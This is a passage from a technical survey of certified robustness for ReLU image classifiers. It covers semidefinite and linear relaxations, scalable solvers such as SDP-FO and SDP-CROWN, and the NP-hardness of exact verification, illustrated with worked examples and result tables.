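Because of the same simplification, the semidefinite program contains only the weights, not the image or ε, so the verifier solves it only once for each pair of labels. For each image, it then runs the network and adds ε times a known number to each margin. For example, y is 1 at the input (0.5, 0) of the small network. The bound proves "y ≤ 1.5" around this input for every ε up to 0.5/2.414, or about 0.207, without another optimisation. The nearest violations begin at a distance of 0.25.

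Simpler bounds also depend only on the weights. One is the product of ε, the square root of the number of inputs, the length of the vector v and the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For the small network with ε = 1, this bound is 2.83. Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, gives 4. The semidefinite bound of 2.41 is lower than both.

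### Training a network on its own bound

Raghunathan and colleagues used the bound to train networks as well as to check them. The usual defence, adversarial training, runs an attack on the training images and adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage. But an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst violation, so training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making violations harder for that attack to find. Training may therefore favour networks that are still vulnerable but on which the attack fails.

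An upper bound has the opposite bias. Where it is loose, the loss is higher than it should be, so training tends to steer away from such networks. This may exclude some good ones, but a low loss is now evidence of robustness. Training also tends to tighten the bound, because minimising it favours weights for which the relaxation loses little.

Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would take far too long, and the dual removes the need for it. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus, for every pair of labels, a weighted penalty:

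D·μ + the sum of the positive ci

The optimiser adjusts the network's weights and the variables c together. It never has to find the best c for the current weights, because any c gives a valid bound.

The slowest part of the penalty to compute is μ, the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c). Its gradient requires only u, the eigenvector of length 1 for μ. A small change to the matrix entry in row i and column j changes μ at the rate ui·uj. Raghunathan and colleagues computed u with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector and does not need the other eigenvectors. When the two largest eigenvalues were very close, the algorithm occasionally failed to converge, and they used a full matrix decomposition instead.

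A classifier for ten digits has 45 pairs of labels. To save time, each training step used only the nine pairs containing one randomly chosen digit, so it needed nine eigenvectors. For images of 784 pixels and a hidden layer of 500 neurons, each matrix has 1,285 rows.

Giving every pair the same weight in the loss worked reasonably well. But some pairs limited the certificate far more often than others, so Raghunathan and colleagues weighted each pair in proportion to the share of training images for which it was critical. They updated these weights every 20 passes through the data. The weighting reduced both the certified bound on the error and the error under attack.

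The variables c also gave a certificate at every stage of training with almost no extra computation. These certificates were nearly as good as those from solving the semidefinite programs fully.

### The certificate for handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, all with 500 hidden neurons. One was trained normally, two with penalties on the spectral or Frobenius norm of the weights, one with adversarial training using PGD, and one with the new penalty. They compared the upper bound on each network's adversarial error with its error under a PGD attack with five random restarts.

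The network trained on the bound mislabelled 4.2 per cent of the unchanged test images. At ε = 0.1, its certificate guarantees that no attack can raise the error above 35 per cent. PGD raised it to 15 or 16 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The method therefore proved 65 per cent of the images safe, and about 15 per cent were misclassified either unchanged or under PGD, which left about 20 per cent undecided. Tjeng and colleagues later applied their exact solver to this network to reduce the undecided share.

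For the other four networks, the semidefinite bound was always tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds, but it was too loose to be useful. The network trained with the Frobenius penalty had a fairly tight bound but was not robust, and PGD caused a large error. PGD caused an error of only 11 per cent in the adversarially trained network, but the certificate was far above that. In both networks trained with norm penalties, PGD alone caused a larger error than the new network's certificate allows for any possible attack.

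For networks trained in other ways, Raghunathan and colleagues solved the dual with a standard solver, which took about 10 minutes for each pair of labels and about 8 hours for a complete model. This averages about 3 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images, but checking a single image still requires solving the nine programs that involve its label.

Raghunathan and colleagues also asked how much of the remaining error came from the method and how much from the small network. A much larger, four-layer network by Madry and colleagues, trained against PGD, had a worst-case error of 11 per cent under the attacks tried on it at ε = 0.3, but had no certificate. At ε = 0.1, the new network's error under PGD was about 5 percentage points higher than that of the adversarially trained network of the same size. They conclude that most of their disadvantage comes from using only one hidden layer,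 not from a conservative bound. The comparison supports this only for the error under attack, and the gap between 16 and 35 per cent may come largely from the bound.

### The rival bound of Kolter and Wong

Kolter and Wong developed another trainable certificate at about the same time. They start from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU, which Tjeng and colleagues also use in their mixed-integer program. This relaxation gives a linear program for each image. As Liu and colleagues explain, Kolter and Wong get a valid bound without solving the program, by using one fixed, feasible choice of dual variables and a backward pass through the network.

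Neither bound is always better. For the small network over the full square, the semidefinite method gives y ≤ 2.41, while the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3, because the semidefinite method handles all the neurons together and the linear method treats them separately. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (−0.5, 0), both neurons are always off. The linear method calculates each neuron's range near the image, so it finds this and gives the exact answer, 0. The semidefinite method does not use the image's position, and its bound is 0.48.

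For a direct comparison, Kolter and Wong supplied a network with the same 500 hidden neurons, trained on their own bound. The results at ε = 0.1 are:

| Network | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other. For example, one upper bound is 99 per cent on a network where PGD reaches an error of only 15 per cent. A high bound from one method is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable, because the network may just not have been trained for that method. The table also does not show which network is more robust, because the ranges for their true error overlap. The range is 15 to 35 per cent for the first network and 22 to 26 per cent for the second.

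Raghunathan and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary and suggest combining them. The linear method had the advantage of already working for deeper networks. Kolter and Wong used it to train a four-layer convolutional network with a certified error of at most 5.7 per cent. The semidefinite derivation relies on the gradient of a single hidden layer. With more layers, the activation slopes of different layers are multiplied together, and the objective is no longer quadratic. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) also bounds the slope, but uses a series of larger semidefinite programs to handle several layers. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead introduces a new relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth.

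## What did it take to extend the semidefinite bound to deep networks?

In their second method, from November 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues describe the network's neurons instead of its slopes. They replace each ReLU with three short algebraic conditions, which have the same form in every layer. The new bound is much tighter on real networks, but a general solver can compute it only for small ones. Most later work has tried to reduce the computation it requires.

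### Three conditions for a ReLU

For a neuron with pre-activation z and output h, the conditions are:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h(h − z) = 0

The third line makes h equal to either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of them. Together, the three lines describe the ReLU exactly, without a binary variable. The products h·h and h·z are now the difficulty, because an equation between products is not convex.

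The limits on the inputs can also take this form. An input x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which is equivalent to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

As in the first method, we list the constant 1 and all the variables, which are now the inputs and the neuron outputs, and let the matrix P contain the product of every pair. Each condition is then linear in the entries of P. For the first neuron of the small network, the third condition is that the entry for h1·h1 equals the sum of the entries for h1·x1 and h1·x2. The only non-convex requirement left is that P has rank one. Dropping it gives a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on the violation.

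In a deeper network, the list contains the neurons of every layer, and each layer's outputs serve as the inputs to the next. These outputs also need limits l and u, which Raghunathan and colleagues compute by interval arithmetic. The bound is still valid without these intermediate limits, but in their experiments it then certified fewer than 10 per cent of the images.

### The links between neurons

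Raghunathan and colleagues compare their relaxation with the triangle relaxation on the same two neurons as our small network. We can see the difference most easily with the arrows from the previous section. Each variable's value is the projection of its arrow onto the fixed arrow for the constant 1. An input between −1 and 1 has an arrow of length at most 1. The condition h(h − z) = 0 makes the arrow h perpendicular to h − z, so the tip of h lies on a sphere with the arrow z as a diameter. The value of h is therefore at most half the sum of z's value and the length of z's arrow.

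At the input (1, 1), the arrows for x1 and x2 both have projection 1 and length at most 1, so they coincide. Their difference has length zero, which forces h2 = 0, as in the real network. The triangle relaxation allows h2 = 1 at this input.

The semidefinite program also links the two neurons over the whole square. The squared lengths of the arrows x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 add up to at most 4, so the two arrows cannot both have length 2. The sum of their lengths is at most 2√2, which gives:

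y ≤ (value of x1) + ½ · 2√2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414

The first semidefinite method gave the same number, and the triangle relaxation gave 3.

The semidefinite program isn't always the tighter of the two. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that for a single ReLU in isolation, the triangle is tighter. It also does better in the small balls around (−0.5, 0), where the neurons are off at most inputs:

| Ball | True maximum of y | First semidefinite bound | Triangle relaxation | New semidefinite bound |
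|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (−0.5, 0), ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.08 |
| centre (−0.5, 0), ε = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| centre (0, 0), ε = 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 3 | 2.41 |

A verifier can combine them by adding the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program. For all three balls, this gives the lower of the last two numbers.

The links matter more as the network gets wider. Raghunathan and colleagues consider n inputs between −1 and 1 and n neurons, with each weight randomly set to 1 or −1, and bound the sum of the neurons. The linear bound is always at least n²/2, because at the zero input the triangle allows every neuron to output n/2, although the true output is 0. With very high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times n^1.5. The ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √n.

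### Three networks trained for other purposes

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the bound on three digit classifiers, none of which had been trained for it. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one trained using the first semidefinite bound and the other using Kolter and Wong's linear bound. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained against PGD. The table gives the error under PGD and the share of images that each method failed to certify, for 1,000 random test images and ε = 0.1.

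| Network | Error under PGD | New semidefinite bound | Linear program | First semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Trained on the linear bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Trained against PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The new bound was the best on every network, even those trained to make one of the other bounds tight. On the first network it also beat the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which gave an upper bound of 30 per cent, presumably because many of its searches ran out of time.

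On a typical image, 20 per cent of the hidden neurons in the second network are unstable, compared with 75 per cent in the first. The linear bound is therefore close to the true value for the second network but useless for the first.

The images that the new bound failed to certify seem fragile. After a PGD attack, the correct label still led by an average of 4.5 points for the certified images, but by only 1.2 for the uncertified ones. A stronger attack might find violations for some of these.

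### Why the general solver runs out of memory

The matrix P has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each hidden neuron, so it has 1,285 rows for the networks with 500 hidden neurons and 1,135 for the deeper one. Unlike in the first method, the program depends on the limits around a particular image, so the verifier has to solve it again for each image. This took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Solving the semidefinite program for the full MNIST test set would take almost six months.

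General solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the allowed set. According to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), the running time of these methods grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and their memory use with the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. A network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

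### When the relaxation is exact

Even with unlimited memory, the bound might not equal the true maximum. If the best P has rank one, the bound is exact and P contains a real worst-case input. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied when this happens for a variant of the attack problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input, measured in the l2 norm, that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

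Zhang gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the relaxation to be exact for a single neuron. If the starting input is −1 and the output must come within ρ of 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. With ρ = 0.4, the output must reach 0.6, so the nearest suitable input is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6, which the relaxation finds. With ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2 and the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives only 1.04. Its solution has an input value of −0.28, at which the real neuron outputs 0.

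For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if ρ is small enough and the target is not too far from the starting pre-activations. It is also exact if ρ is so large that the original input already qualifies.

With several layers, the semidefinite relaxation is usually loose. Zhang's example passes the neuron's output through a second ReLU, which has no effect because the output is never negative. The true distance for ρ = 0.4 is still 1.6, but the relaxed distance falls to 1.43. In Zhang's tests on a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in 100 per cent of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers.

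Even so, the method is not exact for every classifier with one hidden layer. The small network has only one, and its bound is 2.41 while its true maximum is 2. The usual attack problem corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit in Zhang's variant, where he found the relaxation generally loose. A loose bound can still give a certificate if it is below zero, as the network with three hidden layers in the 2018 experiments shows.

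*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes removing the looseness by repeatedly solving the relaxation and adding linear constraints that exclude the false solution. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, but every round requires solving another semidefinite program.

### Solving the program without storing the matrix

Dathathri and colleagues kept the relaxation and replaced the solver. As in the first method, they work on the dual problem and correct for an eigenvalue with the wrong sign, so any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. Their solver, SDP-FO, repeats two steps:

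1. Find the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the current multipliers, together with its eigenvector.
2. Use the eigenvector to compute how the bound changes with each multiplier, and move the multipliers in the direction that lowers it.

For the first step, Dathathri and colleagues again use the Lanczos algorithm. Each multiplication of the matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. The solver never has to store the matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Because Lanczos is approximate, they recompute the final eigenvalue with a full decomposition, which takes 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

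They applied SDP-FO to convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 neurons. The table gives the share of 500 test images that each method proved robust. The PGD column gives the share for which the attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper bound on the share that any valid method can prove robust.

| Network | ε | Survived PGD | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
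| MNIST, 10,000 neurons | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 neurons | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 neurons | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

On the largest network, almost a third of the images survived PGD, but the method could not certify them. Dathathri and colleagues report that this gap grew in preliminary tests on even larger networks. The solver is also slow, taking up to three hours per image on a graphics processor.

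Dathathri and colleagues also retested the three networks from 2018. On the one trained against PGD, SDP-FO certified 91.0 per cent of the images, up from 82 per cent, while the attack failed on 93.4 per cent. The improvement came from better limits on the neurons, not from the solver, which gave slightly worse bounds than a commercial interior-point solver on the same problems. They computed the limits with CROWN, a fast method described below, instead of interval arithmetic. Their linear program certified 26.6 per cent of the images on this network and 39.5 per cent on the one trained on the first semidefinite bound. In 2018 the figures were 0 and 3 per cent, so the earlier comparison probably made linear programming look weaker than it is.

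The semidefinite form also suits some properties that a mixed-integer linear program cannot express directly. Dathathri and colleagues took a network that generates images of digits from a short code and checked whether small changes to the code kept the squared error of the image below a limit. A squared error is quadratic, so it fits into the objective without further approximation. SDP-FO certified half of the test cases for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

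### Smaller matrices and extra constraints

Using the order of the layers can also reduce the computation. Each ReLU condition involves only neurons in neighbouring layers, so most entries of P appear in no constraint except the one on P's eigenvalues. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) uses results from graph theory to replace P with smaller overlapping matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers.

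The saving depends on the network's shape. With 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, a matrix with 1,101 rows becomes ten matrices with 201 rows each. In the 2018 network with three hidden layers, the largest matrix would still have 985 of the original 1,135 rows, because most of the variables are pixels.

Batten and colleagues also add linear cuts, which exclude false solutions but no real run of the network. The triangle's upper line is one such cut. In the small network, adding it lowers the bound for ε = 0.2 from 0.08 to the exact value, 0. Batten and colleagues report that the combined method verifies more cases than other relaxations and is ten times as fast as earlier semidefinite methods.

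The bound still became loose on large networks. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio generated more cuts by multiplying linear constraints together. For example, 1 − x1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x2 ≥ 0 imply 1 − x1 − x2 + x1·x2 ≥ 0, which is linear in the entries of P. There are too many such products to include them all, so the method adds them step by step. The share of certified cases rose from 35 to 70 per cent on MNIST networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0 to 82 per cent on networks with about 10,000.

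*(DNN)^2* (2026) follows a different approach, low-rank factorisation, which stores P as the product of a narrow matrix and its transpose.

### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

The methods above still solve a semidefinite program for each query. More recent work uses a formula from the semidefinite relaxation in bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN. Bound propagation places a straight line above or below each ReLU and carries the resulting linear bound back through the layers to the inputs. It doesn't need a general solver, so it is fast even on large networks. α-CROWN, a later version, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to improve the bound.

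These methods work well when the input set is a box. They do badly when it is an l2 ball, because they choose their lines for a box around the ball. With n inputs, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes of the lines but compute a smaller constant term for the ball. The small network shows the effect if we replace the input square with the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Each pre-activation then lies between −√2 and √2, so the triangle's upper line is h ≤ z/2 + √2/2. Adding the two lines gives

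y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.414.

The pair of pre-activations lies in a disc, so both neurons cannot be at their worst point at once. The two constants of √2/2 can therefore be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1, instead of by adding them, which gives √2. The new bound is y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. With n neurons, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n. Finding it requires one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs a matrix.

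The largest network tested is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. For an l2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 per cent of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5 per cent. PGD found no adversarial example for 72.5 per cent of the images.

However, Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much any change to the input can change the output. A simple bound that multiplies the layers' constants already certified 47.5 per cent of these images in about a second. SDP-CROWN also does not always match a full semidefinite program. On a small MNIST network it certified 32.5 per cent of the images, compared with a reported 53 per cent for a low-rank solver for the full program.

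That last figure may be too high. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same benchmarks, reports that only 50.5 per cent of the images survived PGD on this network. If the images and settings were identical, the low-rank solver certified some images that have violations.

The follow-up mainly addresses networks without a small Lipschitz constant. In each layer, SDP-CROWN encloses the possible pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. The weights of an ordinary network tilt and flatten the true set, so this ellipsoid can be far too wide in some directions. The follow-up also keeps an exact description of how the weights transform the previous layer's set. This would normally require a large semidefinite constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which the method replaces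 with a stricter condition that is easier to check. In every row, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries, suitably scaled, must stay below a limit. The follow-up also optimises the slopes of the lines together with the constants.

The table gives the certified share of images for l2 balls, without branch and bound:

| Network | Survived PGD | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 version |
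|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, small Lipschitz constant | 72.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% |

The gains were largest on the two ordinary networks, where the first version had done poorly. On the last of these, the time per image rose from about 8 to 25 seconds. Adding branch and bound raised the certified share to 49 per cent.

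The results in this table are not comparable with those of Dathathri and colleagues, who used l-infinity balls. An l-infinity ball is already a box, so SDP-CROWN's correction for the shape of the ball offers no such advantage there.

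## Why do these methods struggle with large networks?

Unless P = NP, no exact verifier can be fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into a question about a network. But the number of neurons explains little of the variation in how long trained networks take to verify, which can differ enormously between networks of the same size.

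### A logic puzzle inside a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each with three entries. An entry is a variable or its negation. A solution makes at least one entry in every clause true. For example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, translate such a puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the example, the output is:

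y = |x1 − ½| + |x2 − ½| + |x3 − ½| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1)

Each absolute value takes two neurons, because |x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). This value is at most ½ and reaches ½ only if x is 0 or 1. The last two terms represent the clauses, and when the inputs are 0 or 1, each ReLU in these terms is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false.

So y can reach 1.5 only at a solution of the puzzle. The input (1, 0, 0) is a solution, and y is 1.5 there. At (0, 0, 0) the first clause is false, and y is 0.5. The claim "y < 1.5" is therefore false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For a puzzle with n variables and m clauses, the network needs 2n + m neurons, and the limit on y becomes n/2. A verifier that was fast on all networks could solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known algorithm can do that.

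Sälzer and Lange wrote their proof partly to repair the original one by Katz and colleagues, which used a different test meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, that test requires ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) to lie between 0 and 0.1. Every input between 0 and 1 passes, including x = 0.5, which gives 0. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a later version.

The other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues argued that one can run the network on the violating input, but they did not rule out that every such input needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check the on/off pattern of the neurons. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a violating input in polynomial time if one exists.

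The problem stays NP-hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks in which each neuron has at most two non-zero input weights, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Removing most of the connections or rounding the weights to a few values therefore doesn't eliminate the worst-case difficulty.

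Accepting a small error does not remove the difficulty either, according to a result cited in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023). The paper also shows that smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid raise a more basic difficulty, because nobody knows whether any algorithm can always finish with the correct answer for these networks. This question is equivalent to a problem about the exponential function that has been open since the 1950s.

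### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. The proof relies on networks built to encode logic problems, and engineers do not train classifiers for that purpose, so it cannot be used to predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and so up to 2^300 on/off patterns. One can give such a network to a general logic solver by listing "on" and "off" as alternatives for each neuron. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver may then try every combination, calling a linear-arithmetic solver each time. Katz and colleagues report that this does happen in practice, so the approach works only for very small networks.

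Reluplex postpones the choice between treating a neuron as "on" or "off". It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its pre-activation, corrects these errors one at a time, and splits into the two cases only when it has to. In all the tests, it split well under 300 neurons along any one branch, but it still timed out on one property with a large input region.

Sälzer and Lange's proof also suggests that the number of unstable ReLUs is a better measure of difficulty than the total number of neurons. They show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. A stable ReLU is a linear equation, so it need not count towards this limit. With k unstable ReLUs, a verifier needs to solve at most 2^k linear programs.

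### Unstable neurons and running time

Tjeng and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters. The table gives per-image averages for six of their networks. The first classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 8/255, and the others classify MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out (of 9) | Time (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, trained on Kolter and Wong's bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.2 | 0.31% |
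| Large convolutional, trained on Kolter and Wong's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, trained on Kolter and Wong's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Small convolutional, trained against PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 | 3.00% |
| One hidden layer, trained on the first semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 | 16.45% |
| Two hidden layers, trained against PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 | 0% |

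The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained against PGD took 39 times as long to verify. It had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons, and the verifier could rule out only half as many wrong labels before the search.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully predict running time either. The residual network has over six times as many as the network with 500 neurons, yet it took a twentieth of the time. Tjeng and colleagues find that running time depends on both the unstable neurons and the wrong labels that remain. It also depends on how much of the problem the relaxed bound resolves before any branching. The search explored three nodes or fewer on 95 per cent of the images for the residual network, but needed at least 39 nodes on half of the images for the 500-neuron network.

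The 1,200-second time limit makes the 500-neuron network look easier than it is. Timeouts account for 197 seconds of its 312-second average, which would be higher without the limit.

The residual network mislabels 72.93 per cent of the test images even without an attack. A mislabelled image is already a violation, so the solver should need little time for it. Tjeng and colleagues do not say whether the average time includes these images. If it does, and if they took no time, the average for the correctly labelled images would be about 56 seconds, and 1.1 per cent of those images would have timed out. Both figures are still far below those of the 500-neuron network. But a network can also be easy to verify because it has learned little, as when it gives every image the same label.

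Tjeng and colleagues also made the 500-neuron network easier to verify without removing any neurons. Many of its weights were close to zero, so they set the smallest 80 per cent of the hidden-layer weights and 25 per cent of the output-layer weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the timeouts from 16.45 to 3.23 per cent, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent. The upper bound on the adversarial error fell from 30.81 to 18.26 per cent, but this bound applies only to the new network.

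### Two methods on the same 500 neurons

The 500-neuron network allows a direct comparison of the exact solver with the semidefinite bound, because Raghunathan and colleagues trained it for their first method. Their bound shows that its adversarial error is at most 34.77 per cent. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues puts the error between 14.36 and 30.81 per cent.

The solver did better overall, but not on every image. Tjeng and colleagues note that the semidefinite method certified 372 images on which their solver timed out. If both methods used the full test set of 10,000 images, the results combine as follows:

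| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Proved robust by both methods | 6,151 |
| Proved robust by the exact solver only | 768 |
| Proved robust by the semidefinite bound only | 372 |
| Mislabelled, either unchanged or after a change the solver found | 1,436 |
| Undecided | 1,273 |

Together, the two methods lower the upper bound on the error to about 27.1 per cent.

The 372 images are surprising because the first semidefinite bound depends on an image only through the correct label's lead. The solver could not finish on these images even with the exact range of every neuron around each one. About 60 per cent of the neurons were unstable, and the solver could not rule out any wrong label in advance, so it had to branch many times.

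Applying the less compute-intensive semidefinite bound first would have been sensible for this network, because it would have left the solver with 3,477 images instead of 10,000.

The lower end of the range is also uncertain. Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD attack caused an error of about 15 per cent, slightly more than the 14.36 per cent from the solver. Perhaps the attack found violations in some of the images on which the solver timed out, or the two tests did not allow exactly the same changes.

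### Larger perturbations

The same network becomes harder to verify as ε grows, because more neurons can change state. Katz and colleagues timed Reluplex on an ACAS Xu network around one input, and for every ε they tried, it proved that no perturbation within ε changed the network's advice.

| ε | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

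Making ε ten times as large multiplied the time by about 2,400. But once the ball contains a violation, the solver may finish sooner, because it can stop as soon as it finds one. Around another input, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove that there was no violation within 0.025, but 24 seconds to find one within 0.05.

In the two-neuron network, both neurons are always off around the input (−0.5, 0) up to ε = 0.25, so the verifier has nothing to search. Just above 0.25, both are unstable, and there are four cases.

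Large trained networks can have a similar threshold. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network trained for ε = 0.1 and found that its number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. But a network with the same architecture, trained and tested at ε = 0.4, had only 173 unstable neurons on average and took 5 seconds per image to test. A large ε is therefore not necessarily a problem if the network was trained for it.

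The largest input set is the whole input space. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that no small change to any input could change an output by more than a set amount. The proof requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

### How depth loosens the bounds

Errors in the limits on one layer carry over to the next, so a deep network can appear to have many more unstable neurons than it really has. To see this, let h1 and h2 be the hidden neurons of the small network, and feed them into further layers of the same form:

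a′ = ReLU(a + b)

b′ = ReLU(a − b)

Here a and b are the outputs of one layer, and a′ and b′ are the outputs of the next, starting from a = h1 and b = h2. The table gives the upper limits on the first neuron in each layer over the full input square.

| Hidden layer | True maximum | Limit from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 |
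| 6 | 8 | 26 |

Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer but more than three times too high by the sixth. It also classifies the second neuron in every layer as unstable, but from the third layer onwards that neuron is always on, because a is never smaller than b there. With six layers, it classifies seven neurons as unstable, which allows 128 combinations, although only three really are.

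Tighter limits reduce the number of unnecessary binary variables but don't always eliminate them. For the second neuron in the third layer, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −2 on the pre-activation, and a linear program raises it to −1. The neuron still gets a binary variable because this limit is negative, even though it doesn't need one because the true minimum is 0.

Tjeng and colleagues tested digit classifiers with two and three hidden layers. The best bounds that incomplete methods gave on the distance to the nearest violation were further from the exact value in the deeper networks.

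### The price of each step

Even when few neurons are unstable, a larger network makes each step of the search slower, because every node requires a linear program containing the whole network. A hard search on a large network therefore takes long both because it has many nodes and because each one is slow to process. In the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, the 0.1 per cent of searches with the most nodes explored at least 29,770 nodes for the 500-neuron network and 4,239 for the residual one. If these searches ran for the full 1,200 seconds, the solver processed roughly 25 nodes per second for the first network and 3.5 for the second.

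The semidefinite methods do no such search, but their matrices grow with the square of the number of neurons. For the 500-neuron network, the second method's matrix takes up about 13 megabytes in double precision. For the residual network, the matrix would have 110,569 rows and take up about 98 gigabytes, and a general solver needs far more working memory than that.

### The convex relaxation barrier

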